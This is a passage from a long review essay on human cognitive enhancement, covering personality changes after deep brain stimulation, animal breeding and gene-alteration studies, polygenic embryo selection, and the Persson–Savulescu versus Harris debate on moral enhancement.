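Before-and-after tests found less dramatic changes. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports that after three months of stimulation, 40 patients rated themselves as less persistent and less inclined to feel part of something larger than themselves, while their relatives thought they planned ahead less. The study found three significant changes on about 17 scales, but about one would be expected by chance alone.

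### The dispute over how common the changes are

By 2018 many ethicists took it for granted that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* and argued that the belief rested mostly on a few case reports that ethicists kept citing. Pugh and colleagues report that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies in the review gave significant support for a link, and that the studies that investigated a link had no control groups. Gilbert and colleagues worried that the belief might frighten patients into refusing an operation that would help them.

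Their critics mostly accepted that large changes are rare. Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera objected that the search terms had left out too much, and that randomised trials are bad at finding rare side effects. They are right about the trials. If stimulation made 3% of patients more impulsive by two standard deviations and did not affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.06 SD, and a trial would need more than 8,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting it.

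No trial has been nearly that large. *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment* (Ning, Lv and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,274 patients. Average levels of depression, anxiety and overall psychiatric symptoms were similar with and without stimulation. Although many of the trials had serious weaknesses, this is good evidence against a large change in most patients. It provides little evidence about whether a few patients changed a lot. Patients with stimulators became slightly worse at producing words quickly and at ignoring distracting information, so the implant is not a cognitive enhancer.

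The evidence on personality itself is weaker. Wilt and colleagues found very little sign that basic traits change, but most of the studies were small and only one was a randomised trial. The literature has not improved much since. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of ethical research, included 77 papers. Of these, 65 were reviews or opinion pieces and two contained original quantitative data.

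It is also hard to say what causes the changes that do occur. Parkinson's disease alters mood and personality by itself. After surgery, doctors usually reduce the patient's drugs, which can relieve an impulse control disorder or leave the patient apathetic. In five cases described in *Changes in sensor recorded activity patterns and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, the average dose of dopamine agonists fell by more than half, and so did scores for impulsive behaviour. Someone who can suddenly walk and work again may also behave differently for that reason alone.

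Pugh and colleagues consider how to separate the direct effects of stimulation from the effects of recovery. If a patient's personality changes while the device is on but their movement doesn't improve, recovery can't be the explanation. Usually both change together, and researchers would then need to compare these patients with people who had recovered just as much by other means. Few such people exist, because surgeons usually offer stimulation only when other treatments have failed. Pugh and colleagues conclude that the cause matters less than whether the change is good or bad for the patient.

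That is reasonable for a clinic, but the cause matters a great deal for enhancement. A healthy person with an implant has no illness to recover from, so they would avoid most of the changes if recovery causes them, but would be exposed to them if the current does.

### A patient who controlled her own electrode

The clearest case of an implant taking over someone's motives comes from a 1986 report in the journal *Pain*, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). Surgeons had placed an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, which grew stronger when she turned it up.

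At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the stimulator to get a stronger current. She kept using it despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

Like many addicts, she evidently didn't want to live that way, at least some of the time. Her case is extreme but not unique. A 2005 report describes a man with Parkinson's disease who became fond of the morphine-like feeling he got from switching his stimulator on and off. An implant whose settings the user can't change would remove much of the danger.

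*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay about enhancing people with brain implants, argues that traps like this are less dangerous than they look because they are disabling. Someone who does nothing but press a button can't seize power. It argues that the greater danger is changes that leave people fully capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders. That seems right, because everyone around this woman could see that something had gone wrong, while a researcher who lost some empathy might work as well as ever and nobody might notice.

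### Stimulating healthy people

Researchers can also stimulate the brain from outside the skull, with weak electric currents or magnetic pulses, which lets them test healthy volunteers. The effects on thinking are disappointing. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled experiments that used single sessions of electrical stimulation and found no reliable effect on cognition, though other researchers criticised how they combined the results.

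Some effects on social behaviour are more striking. In 2017 Michel Maréchal and colleagues asked 145 people to roll dice in private and report the results, with certain numbers earning them more money. Stimulating the right prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people control their behaviour, made them cheat much less. In a second experiment, stimulation did not reduce cheating on behalf of someone else.

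An earlier experiment on the same region is less reassuring. Christian Ruff and colleagues found in 2013 that stimulation made people share more fairly when their partner could punish them, but less fairly when the partner couldn't. It did not change people's opinions about what was fair. As with the repeated games, someone who behaves well under threat of punishment may not do so without it. These were brief laboratory experiments with small sums of money, and none tested whether repeated stimulation has lasting effects on character.

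Trials of implants that let paralysed people control computers have focused on safety and how well the devices work. In 2023 the American BrainGate project reported on 14 people who had lived with its implants for more than 12,000 days in total. None had died or become permanently more disabled because of the device, but the report covered medical harm, not personality.

In 2019 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reported interviews with six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The implant recorded brain activity but did not stimulate the brain. Its warnings gave one woman the confidence to do things she had been afraid to do. She came to feel that the device was part of her, and she grieved when she had to have it removed.

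## Selecting genes for intelligence in animals and embryos

Nobody has yet grown up with genes chosen or altered to make them much more intelligent, so the closest evidence comes from animals. Researchers have bred rats for maze running and fish for brain size, and have altered single genes in mice, then checked what else changed.

### Rats bred to run a maze

In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats by how many wrong turns they took in a maze. In each generation he mated the best performers with each other and the worst with each other. After seven generations the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" strains barely overlapped. He also had mothers of each strain raise pups of the other, so differences in mothering can't explain the result.

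In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that some ordinary rats were bright and others dull, and the "bright" ones then did slightly better. Some people concluded that Tryon's expectations had also produced his results, but *Tryon's Rat Experiment* points out that machinery ran his tests and that his strains differed far more than the students' rats did.

Breeding had made Tryon's bright rats better at his maze, but not more intelligent in general. The maze was a series of T-junctions, which rats probably learned as a fixed sequence of turns, according to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a review of a later maze experiment. In 1949 L. V. Searle gave both strains a wide range of other tests, and the bright rats did better on only some. They were keener on food, the reward in Tryon's maze, but less keen to escape from water. They were also timid in open spaces, while the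 dull rats were timid around mechanical devices, which was a handicap in an automated maze.

Tryon had evidently selected for any trait that lowered the error count, including appetite and calm around machinery. Selecting people for IQ scores could likewise favour effort or calm.

### Mice with altered genes

A connection between two nerve cells can grow stronger when the first cell releases the chemical glutamate while the second is already active. When this happens, NMDA receptors let calcium into the second cell, which starts the strengthening. Zhuo (2009) explains in *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* that the current through receptors containing a part called NR2B fades three to four times more slowly than the current through receptors with the usual adult part, so more calcium can enter. Young brains have more NR2B than adult brains.

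In 1999 Joe Tsien's team engineered mice to make extra NR2B in the forebrain. These mice were quicker to find a platform hidden under water, better at remembering where they had received a shock, and quicker to learn that the place had become safe again. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) adds that the advantage lasted into old age and that extra NR2B improved memory in rats too.

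The mice also suffered more from lasting pain. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to inflammation. The extra NR2B was present in two forebrain areas that process pain. According to Zhuo, lasting inflammation also raises NR2B in one of those areas in ordinary animals. Chronic pain therefore seems to involve some of the same mechanisms as memory.

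A different mutation had a more attractive side effect, reduced anxiety. The enzyme PDE4B breaks down cAMP, a messenger inside cells that helps to form lasting memories. In *Specific Inhibition of Phosphodiesterase-4B Results in Anxiolysis and Facilitates Memory Acquisition*, McGirr, Lipina and colleagues (2015) screened 7,776 offspring of mice treated with a mutation-causing chemical and found one with a mutation that made the enzyme 27% less active. That mouse's descendants learned the water maze faster than normal mice. They also needed only 5 minutes with an object in its original position to be able to tell that it had moved, while normal mice needed 10.

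The mutant mice were also less anxious. In a maze with food in one arm and bobcat urine in the other, normal mice avoided the urine while the mutants explored both arms equally. The mutants also showed less fear of a place where they had received shocks a week earlier.

Some of the improvement in learning may have come from the lower anxiety, because a frightened mouse explores less and has less to remember. When McGirr and colleagues used brighter lights and a transparent floor a metre above the ground, normal mice no longer noticed that an object had been moved, even after 10 minutes with it. The mutants still noticed after 5 minutes. In the wild, though, a mouse that isn't afraid of the smell of a bobcat is likely to be eaten.

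The size of the change also matters, because the effects of a small reduction in PDE4B did not predict the effects of removing it completely. Mice with no PDE4B were moderately more anxious than normal in some earlier tests, and learned the water maze no faster.

Lee's review covers 47 genetic changes that improved memory in mice, several of which also made the animals less flexible. One group was better at recognising objects but slower to lose an old fear. Another was better at remembering where it had received a shock, but it struggled to find the platform in a water maze after researchers moved it, and it kept burying marbles. Lee suspects that other "smart" mice have side effects nobody has looked for, and recommends testing them all for changes in pain, anxiety and social behaviour.

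### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal's team selected guppies for large or small brains. They let pairs of fish breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size, and did this in three separate populations to reduce the role of chance. After two generations, the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9%.

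In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014), the larger-brained fish settled faster in an unfamiliar tank and explored it more. They released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined, and the females spent more time in the exposed centre of the tank. However, the larger-brained fish were slower to try a new food, which Kotrschal and colleagues attributed to less flexible behaviour. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* also reports that larger-brained females were less likely to approach predators to inspect them.

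It isn't certain that the larger-brained fish are more intelligent. Larger-brained females did better on a test of number and larger-brained males on a test of finding their way, but the biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later experiment with 96 females, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, found no difference between larger- and smaller-brained fish in how they adapted when the rewarded choice kept switching.

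### Why the side effects differ

Overall, the animal studies don't suggest that better learning generally makes an animal calmer, more fearful or more prone to pain. Most genes active in the brain do several jobs, so whether a mutation's side effects were good or bad depended on what else the gene did. As Lee notes, most of these mutations also affected the whole forebrain or the whole body, so a change that helped in one region could do harm in another.

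Other side effects helped produce the good scores. A bold mouse explores more and a hungry rat runs harder for food, so an experimenter who breeds the best performers will tend to select for boldness and hunger too.

None of these experiments measured anything as complex as a human value. The closest they came was measuring what an animal feared or would work for, which changed in most of the experiments. These changes were usually modest, but the gains in ability were usually modest too.

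### Why evolution hasn't already done it

In Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but the effect wears off and the mouse dies. Yudkowsky named "Algernon's law" after the mouse. It holds that any simple change that greatly raised human intelligence would probably have an evolutionary disadvantage. If one mutation could double people's memory without such a disadvantage, its carriers would have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have the mutation.

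The guppies fit this argument fairly well. The larger-brained lines had smaller guts and fewer offspring. But *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that larger brains were associated with better-developed sexual traits in males.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg set out the main exceptions in 2009. One is that some drawbacks no longer matter. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious problem when food was scarce but is trivial in a rich country today. Another is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people may happily accept a change that makes them cleverer but a little less fertile.

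Evolution is also slow, and this exception is the most important one for embryo selection. Suppose each extra SD of intelligence led to 2% more surviving children, and a genetic variant added 0.2 IQ points. Each copy of the variant would then raise the number of children by about 0.03%. At that rate, the variant would take around 16,000 generations, or 400,000 years, to spread from 10% of the gene pool to 90%, which is longer than our species has existed. New, slightly harmful mutations also keep appearing faster than selection can remove them. So there could be thousands of small improvements that evolution hasn't finished making.

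Algernon's law is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of a drug or a single edit that is said to produce a huge gain in intelligence. It is a weaker objection to choosing among variants that millions of healthy people already carry. The objection becomes somewhat stronger if someone combines thousands of those variants in one person, because natural selection has never acted on that combination.

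A more specific hypothesis is that value drift kept evolution from making humans more intelligent. Our cleverest ancestors might have been more likely to reason their way out of their evolved drives, for example by choosing celibacy or devoting themselves to an idea instead of a family. If so, enhancement would take people past the level of intelligence at which human motives remain stable.

The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with higher genetic scores for education had fewer children. But long schooling delays parenthood whatever a person values, and more intelligent Swedish men have tended to have more children. Intelligence may also have stopped rising for simpler reasons, since large heads make birth difficult and large brains take years to mature. Even if the hypothesis is right, people can put other goals ahead of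 reproduction without abandoning kindness, as those of ordinary intelligence do whenever they use contraception.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection begins with ordinary IVF. A clinic fertilises several eggs, lets the embryos grow for about five days and removes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents choose which one to transfer. Selection leaves the embryo's DNA unchanged, so the couple could have had the same child without it.

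The expected gain in IQ over picking an embryo at random is roughly

$$\text{gain} = E_n \times r \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and *E*ₙ is how many SDs the highest-scoring of *n* embryos should be above their average. *E*ₙ is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores vary less than those of unrelated people.

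| Embryos | Gain if *r* = 0.25 | Gain if *r* = 0.35 | Gain if *r* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 4.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 5.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 6.7 points | 9.3 points | 12.0 points |

The middle column matches the scores behind Benson-Tilsen's projection. The left-hand column may be more realistic for some scores, because part of a score's correlation with IQ comes from genetic nurture, which doesn't differ between embryos of the same couple.

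By 2025 two American companies were selling embryo scores for intelligence. Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000, and Herasight charged up to $50,000. Herasight reported that its score correlated with ability at a little over 0.4, even among siblings, which would imply a gain of 6 or 7 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. Nucleus advertisements in the New York subway described IQ as 50% genetic. Even if that figure is right, it is a poor guide to how well the product works, because a score can capture only the variants that researchers have identified.

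Independent geneticists have been less enthusiastic. In 2019 Shai Carmi's team estimated that the top-scoring embryo would have an IQ only about 2.5 points above the average of its siblings. Scores have improved since then, so that figure is probably too low. But many couples don't have ten healthy embryos, and the top-scoring one may not survive. If each transfer has an even chance of producing a baby, and the parents transfer embryos from highest score to lowest until one does, the expected gain from five embryos falls from 4.3 points to about 2.4. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering polygenic embryo screening as a clinical service.

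A gain of 2 to 7 points is much too small to produce the researchers that enhancement advocates want, and choosing from more embryos won't raise it enough. An embryo with a score 10 SD above average would have to be about 14 SD above its siblings, which will never happen by chance. Reaching that score would take extensive gene editing, or several rounds of selection using eggs and sperm grown from embryonic cells, and neither is yet possible in humans.

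### What else selection would change

Breeders have long had a formula for predicting the side effects of selection. If selection changes trait A by Δ*A*, the expected change in trait B, with both changes in SDs, is

$$\Delta B = r_g \times \frac{h_B}{h_A} \times \Delta A$$

The genetic correlation, *r*ᵍ, is the extent to which the same variants influence both traits. The other two terms, *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ, are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. The more heritable trait B is, the more it will change.

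For an illness, trait B is liability, an underlying tendency that varies along a bell curve, and people above a threshold become ill. If 1% of people have the disorder, the threshold is 2.33 SD above the mean. Suppose that selection raises intelligence by 3.3 SD, or 50 points, that the genetic correlation is 0.1, and that the two traits are equally heritable. Average liability then rises by 0.33 SD. This puts the threshold 2.0 SD above the group's mean, so about 2.3% of the group will develop the disorder. If the genetic correlation is -0.1 instead, about 0.4% will.

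The formula gives the same prediction whether the traits share variants because intelligence protects people from an illness or because the same genes affect both separately.

In *Splitting schizophrenia*, Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues (2026) report that intelligence had a genetic correlation of -0.22 with schizophrenia and -0.07 with bipolar disorder. The schizophrenia result is consistent with the lower rates of the illness among more intelligent conscripts.

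Education gave different results, even though it shares most of its genetic influences with intelligence. Its genetic correlation with schizophrenia was almost zero because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Watson and colleagues found this by separating the genetic risk that schizophrenia shares with bipolar disorder from the risk specific to schizophrenia. The shared risk correlated positively with education (0.11) and the specific risk negatively (-0.06). In their model, the shared part includes all the common genetic risk for bipolar disorder, so 0.11 is in effect the genetic correlation between education and bipolar disorder.

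Earlier genome studies estimated that autism has a genetic correlation of about 0.2 with both intelligence and education. The table shows the formula's results for all three conditions, assuming a starting rate of 1%, equal heritabilities and a gain of 3.3 SD in whichever trait the parents select for.

| Condition | Rate after selecting for intelligence | Rate after selecting for education |
|---|---|---|
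| Schizophrenia | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Autism | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The assumption of equal heritability is only approximate. Twin studies put the heritability of schizophrenia at 65 to 80% and that of cognitive ability at 40 to 80%, so the shift in liability to schizophrenia could be from 10% smaller to 40% larger than this assumption implies. The autism figure is for common variants, while many of the rare mutations that cause autism lower intelligence. Autism also isn't a disorder of judgement in the way that mania is, and many autistic people are excellent researchers.

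### Intelligence or education

The difference between the two columns matters because many scores for intelligence borrow data from education. Researchers can ask millions of people how long they stayed in school, but far fewer people have taken a good intelligence test.

In 2021 Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that parents who selected an embryo for education could unintentionally raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder. The direction of this effect is plausible, because in Watson and colleagues' analysis of 381,688 British volunteers, people with a genetic score for bipolar disorder 1 SD above average had about seven weeks' more education. In a smaller group who took a reasoning test, those with a higher genetic score did very slightly worse. Perline Demange and colleagues may have found the reason in 2021. They isolated the genetic variants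 that lengthen people's education without improving their test scores, and found that these variants were associated with more openness to new experiences but also with a higher risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

The danger is small for a couple choosing among five embryos today. If selection raised the child's expected education by 0.29 SD, the risk of bipolar disorder would rise from 1% to about 1.09% according to the formula, or one extra case in roughly 1,100 children. But using the wrong score could be a serious mistake for a project trying to raise IQ by 50 points.

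Even the correct score might mislead. Genetic correlations are estimated from volunteers, and the estimates can depend on who volunteers. Among the British participants who also filled in a mental health questionnaire, a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia went with slightly more education, but the full sample showed no such link. Traits can also appear to share variants because clever people tend to marry each other, or because of genetic nurture. Like any straight-line prediction, the formula may fail for very large changes, as the mice without PDE4B suggest.

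### Personality

The genetic evidence on personality is mildly encouraging. Variants that raise intelligence tend to go with more openness and somewhat less neuroticism, and are only weakly linked to agreeableness. In 2022, Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues found that variants associated with antisocial behaviour tended to go with less education.

But even a weak link could matter if the gain in intelligence were very large. If the genetic correlation between intelligence and agreeableness were -0.1, and the two traits were equally heritable, a gain of 3.3 SD in intelligence would move the average person from the 50th percentile of agreeableness to the 37th. Researchers measure personality mostly through short questionnaires, and their estimates may not be accurate enough to rule out a correlation of that size.

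Parents could offset some side effects by selecting embryos on two genetic scores at once. For example, they could choose the embryo with the best combination of high predicted intelligence and low risk of bipolar disorder. They would give up little intelligence, because the two are almost unrelated genetically. They can't yet do much about callousness or the desire for power, because the available genetic scores for such traits are too weak to distinguish between embryos.

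## Whether greater intelligence is dangerous without better motives

Embryo scores can't yet pick out callousness, and no drug reliably makes people kinder, so a method that greatly raised intelligence might well leave people's motives unchanged. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that greatly raising intelligence without improving motives would put everyone in danger. They called for research on moral enhancement, which *Moral Enhancement* defines as giving ourselves morally better motives. The philosopher John Harris replied that the only reliable ways to make people behave better are upbringing, education and greater intelligence.

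### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the argument in full. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, gives small groups and even single people the means to harm millions.
3. In a population as large as the world's, a few people will want to use those means, unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
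4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. So until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger.

They also thought that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

The words "in one respect" leave open whether the benefits of progress are larger. But a comparison by Persson and Savulescu, which Fenton quotes in *The perils of failing to enhance*, suggests they aren't. Persson and Savulescu wrote that it would be "almost crazy" to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton answers that the gains from science look small only to people who are already comfortable, and that someone with an incurable disease or failing crops could gain a great deal.

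Persson and Savulescu (2011) went further in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. They use "Ultimate Harm" for an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Technology first made this possible around the middle of the twentieth century, and they speculate that progress has been bad on balance since then and will remain so until people can handle its products responsibly. Their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, also covers disasters that nobody intends, such as climate change.

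The third premise depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance *p* of trying within ten years. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| People with the means | If *p* is 1 in a million | If *p* is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 63% |

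Nobody knows the real value of *p*, but the table shows that making everyone ten times less likely to try does not reduce the risk if ten times as many people get the means. Harris similarly says that moral enhancement would at best reduce malevolence, while the argument requires it to eliminate the risk. The table also suggests that a thousand enhanced researchers would pose less danger themselves than the millions of other people who could misuse their discoveries, unless great power made the researchers much more likely to do harm.

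The second and third premises have some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993. The attack caused no known infections, apparently because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. So groups that want to kill large numbers of people exist, and a lack of skill has sometimes stopped them.

### Whether harming is easier than helping

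Persson and Savulescu cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 as an example of how easy it is to do harm. They said it is almost never possible to save that many lives as quickly. Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". He gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board. Harris also said that giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes no longer than the shootings did.

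Persson and Savulescu replied that Schuringa could save those people only because someone was about to kill them. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but very few ever get a chance to save as many lives. They also compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed but stays up only if nearly all the cards stay in place. So nobody who saves a life at one moment can take credit for all the years that follow.

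Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous, even though Persson and Savulescu are right that harming is generally easier. The effect depends on whether extra ability helps attackers more than it helps everyone else. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that if destruction takes little understanding and protection takes a lot, extra ability should do more for protection. Persson and Savulescu's own example of smallpox fits this. Colonists spread it with infected blankets, which took hardly any medical knowledge, while the vaccine took research. In 2011 they also mentioned an experimental Ebola vaccine that was impractical because people needed it within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators approved a practical one in 2019.

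Aum Shinrikyo's failure is evidence on the other side, because its members needed more skill than they had. Attackers can also choose one weapon, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. The balance probably varies by technology. Researchers could study it by comparing the expertise needed to make past weapons with the expertise needed to defend against them, and by comparing how many years the defences took to arrive.

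### What clearer thinking can fix

Harris argues that much immoral behaviour comes from bad reasoning. Racists, for instance, usually hold false beliefs about other groups or generalise recklessly from a few cases, and education and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism over the past century. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but doubt that it removes the underlying hostility, which they think can flare up again when resources are scarce. They cite the killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

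Harris also says that stupidity may be as dangerous as malice. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have global village idiots, and gives the Chernobyl nuclear accident as an example of how much damage negligence can do. Cognitive enhancement might prevent such accidents, whereas moral enhancement wouldn't. Persson and Savulescu accept this, since they had claimed only that better motives are necessary for safety, not sufficient.

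Harris's remaining practical objection is that if the world delays cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, people will go on dying of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Fenton adds that moral enhancement itself needs scientific advances, and Gordon and Ragonese develop the same objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu responded that they had never asked for a halt, and that some of the research that cognitive enhancement speeds up should go into improving motives. The two sides are therefore closer than their tone suggests, though they still disagree about whether anyone should try to change motives directly.

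### Changing motives directly

Harris takes his main objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, people would no longer be choosing to do right, and there would be no virtue in it.

Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person would refuse to torture someone for the same reasons that a kind person refuses today, and that nobody thinks kind people are less free than cruel ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) they defend a thought experiment called the God Machine, an imaginary computer that reads everyone's mind and changes a person's decision just before they commit murder, torture or rape. They admit that it would take away some freedom, but think that preventing such acts would be worth it. *Enharrisment* explains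 that the machine isn't moral enhancement as they define it, because someone who wanted to kill would still have the same motives until the machine stepped in.

The objection about freedom is weak against a treatment that someone chooses in order to act on values they already hold, but much stronger against a compulsory one. Persson and Savulescu's third premise seems to require compulsion, because the few people who want to kill millions are the least likely to volunteer.

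Harris also doubts that any treatment could remove bad feelings and leave good ones alone. Hatred of someone who tortures children, for example, is part of caring about the children. The citalopram experiment supports his doubt, since the drug made people less willing both to accept shocks themselves and to give them to a stranger. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects that if changing people's emotions in an attractive direction counts as moral enhancement, then alcohol and ecstasy can also be moral enhancers.

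Another difficulty is that time and money are limited, so caring more about some people can mean doing less for others (Ahlskog, 2017, *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*). Suppose someone divides her efforts in proportion to how much she cares, with 70% going to herself, 25% to family and friends, and 5% to strangers. If a drug doubles her concern for family and friends, their share rises to 40%, but the strangers' share falls to 4%. If a drug instead halves her concern for herself, family and friends get 38% and strangers nearly 8%. Ahlskog therefore recommends reducing self-interest and raising cognitive ability. He intends this for problems like climate change, in which ordinary people each do a little harm, and says it wouldn't work on psychopaths or on the few people who want to cause a catastrophe.

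Greater intelligence alone may not solve such problems either. In the repeated games, cleverer players cooperated because their partners could retaliate. A person who flies less shares the benefit with billions of others and gets almost none of it, and nobody retaliates against someone who doesn't fly less.

### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from status quo bias, a preference for the way things are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with cheaper but less reliable service. About 60% of each group preferred the service they already had, and about 6% preferred the other group's service.

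Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. They would ask anyone who thinks that making people more intelligent would be bad overall whether making people less intelligent would be good. Almost everyone says no, which commits them to thinking that the present level is better than the levels just above and just below it. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and few of them can be better than the levels on both sides. Anyone who thinks the present level is one of those few should explain why, or else suspect that they are biased.

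Bostrom and Ord also offer a second version. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel it out. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the beginning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. If so, they argue, it should also be good to give people the therapy when there is no poison. The removal of lead from petrol was a partial real-life case, and people who worry about enhancement don't call for it to be reversed.

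Fenton notes that Persson and Savulescu's argument implies an optimum level of intelligence, which is the kind of claim the test challenges. They could answer that knowledge is hard to undo. If people became less intelligent, nuclear weapons would still exist, but less competent people would control them. If people became more intelligent, they might invent something worse. Both changes could then be bad whatever the present level was, so the argument would not depend on our happening to be at the best level. This is a fair answer, but it works only if new weapons outpace new protections, which their first premise did not establish.

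The best answer to the test is that institutions are adapted to present levels of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because clothes, vehicles and buildings fit people of today's height. Audits, elections and courts similarly fit people of today's intelligence. An auditor catches fraud partly because few fraudsters are much cleverer than auditors. If everyone became less intelligent, fewer people could run these institutions well, and if a few became far more intelligent, they might be able to get round them. The present level would then be near a peak because people built their institutions around it.

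Bostrom and Ord treat adjustments of this kind as one-off disruptions, which permanent benefits should outweigh. That is convincing when a whole population gains a few points over several decades, since average scores rose by more than that in the twentieth century and schools and courts coped. The argument is weaker when a small group gains 50 points, because a one-off disruption can be irreversible if the group takes control before anyone has adapted.

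The test is also weaker for large gains. If the best level were 10 points above the present one, a gain of 5 points would bring people closer to it, but a gain of 50 would leave them 40 points too high. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. It therefore gives only limited support to advocates of strong enhancement, including Benson-Tilsen, who applies it to the risk from AI.

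### Reason as a source of values or as a tool

The dispute rests on an old disagreement about whether thinking can change what a person ultimately wants. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason is the "slave of the passions". On his view, reasoning can show that a belief is false or that a plan won't work, and a desire based on the mistake may then disappear. But reasoning can't give someone a new goal unless the goal serves something they already care about. If Hume is right, greater intelligence will make people better at getting what they already want, whether that is to help others or to hurt them.

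Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning can lead people further than they meant to go. People who live together have to justify their behaviour to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else. They need reasons that count the interests of everyone in the group equally. Once they reason this way, they may notice that their group is only one among many, and that "because it benefits us" is no better a justification to outsiders. The same reasoning extends to all of humanity and then to animals.

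Someone who follows this argument can still refuse to act on it. Hume would say it motivates only people who already care about being able to justify themselves. Most people care about that at least a little, so Singer's process could work on them and fail on a psychopath. Persson and Savulescu take a similar middle position. They think acting well requires both sound judgement and enough sympathy to outweigh selfish desires, and they accuse Harris of writing as if knowing what is right were enough. Harris recognises weakness of will, but he says it calls for something like "stiffening the sinews" rather than moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that this is another way of describing stronger motivation.

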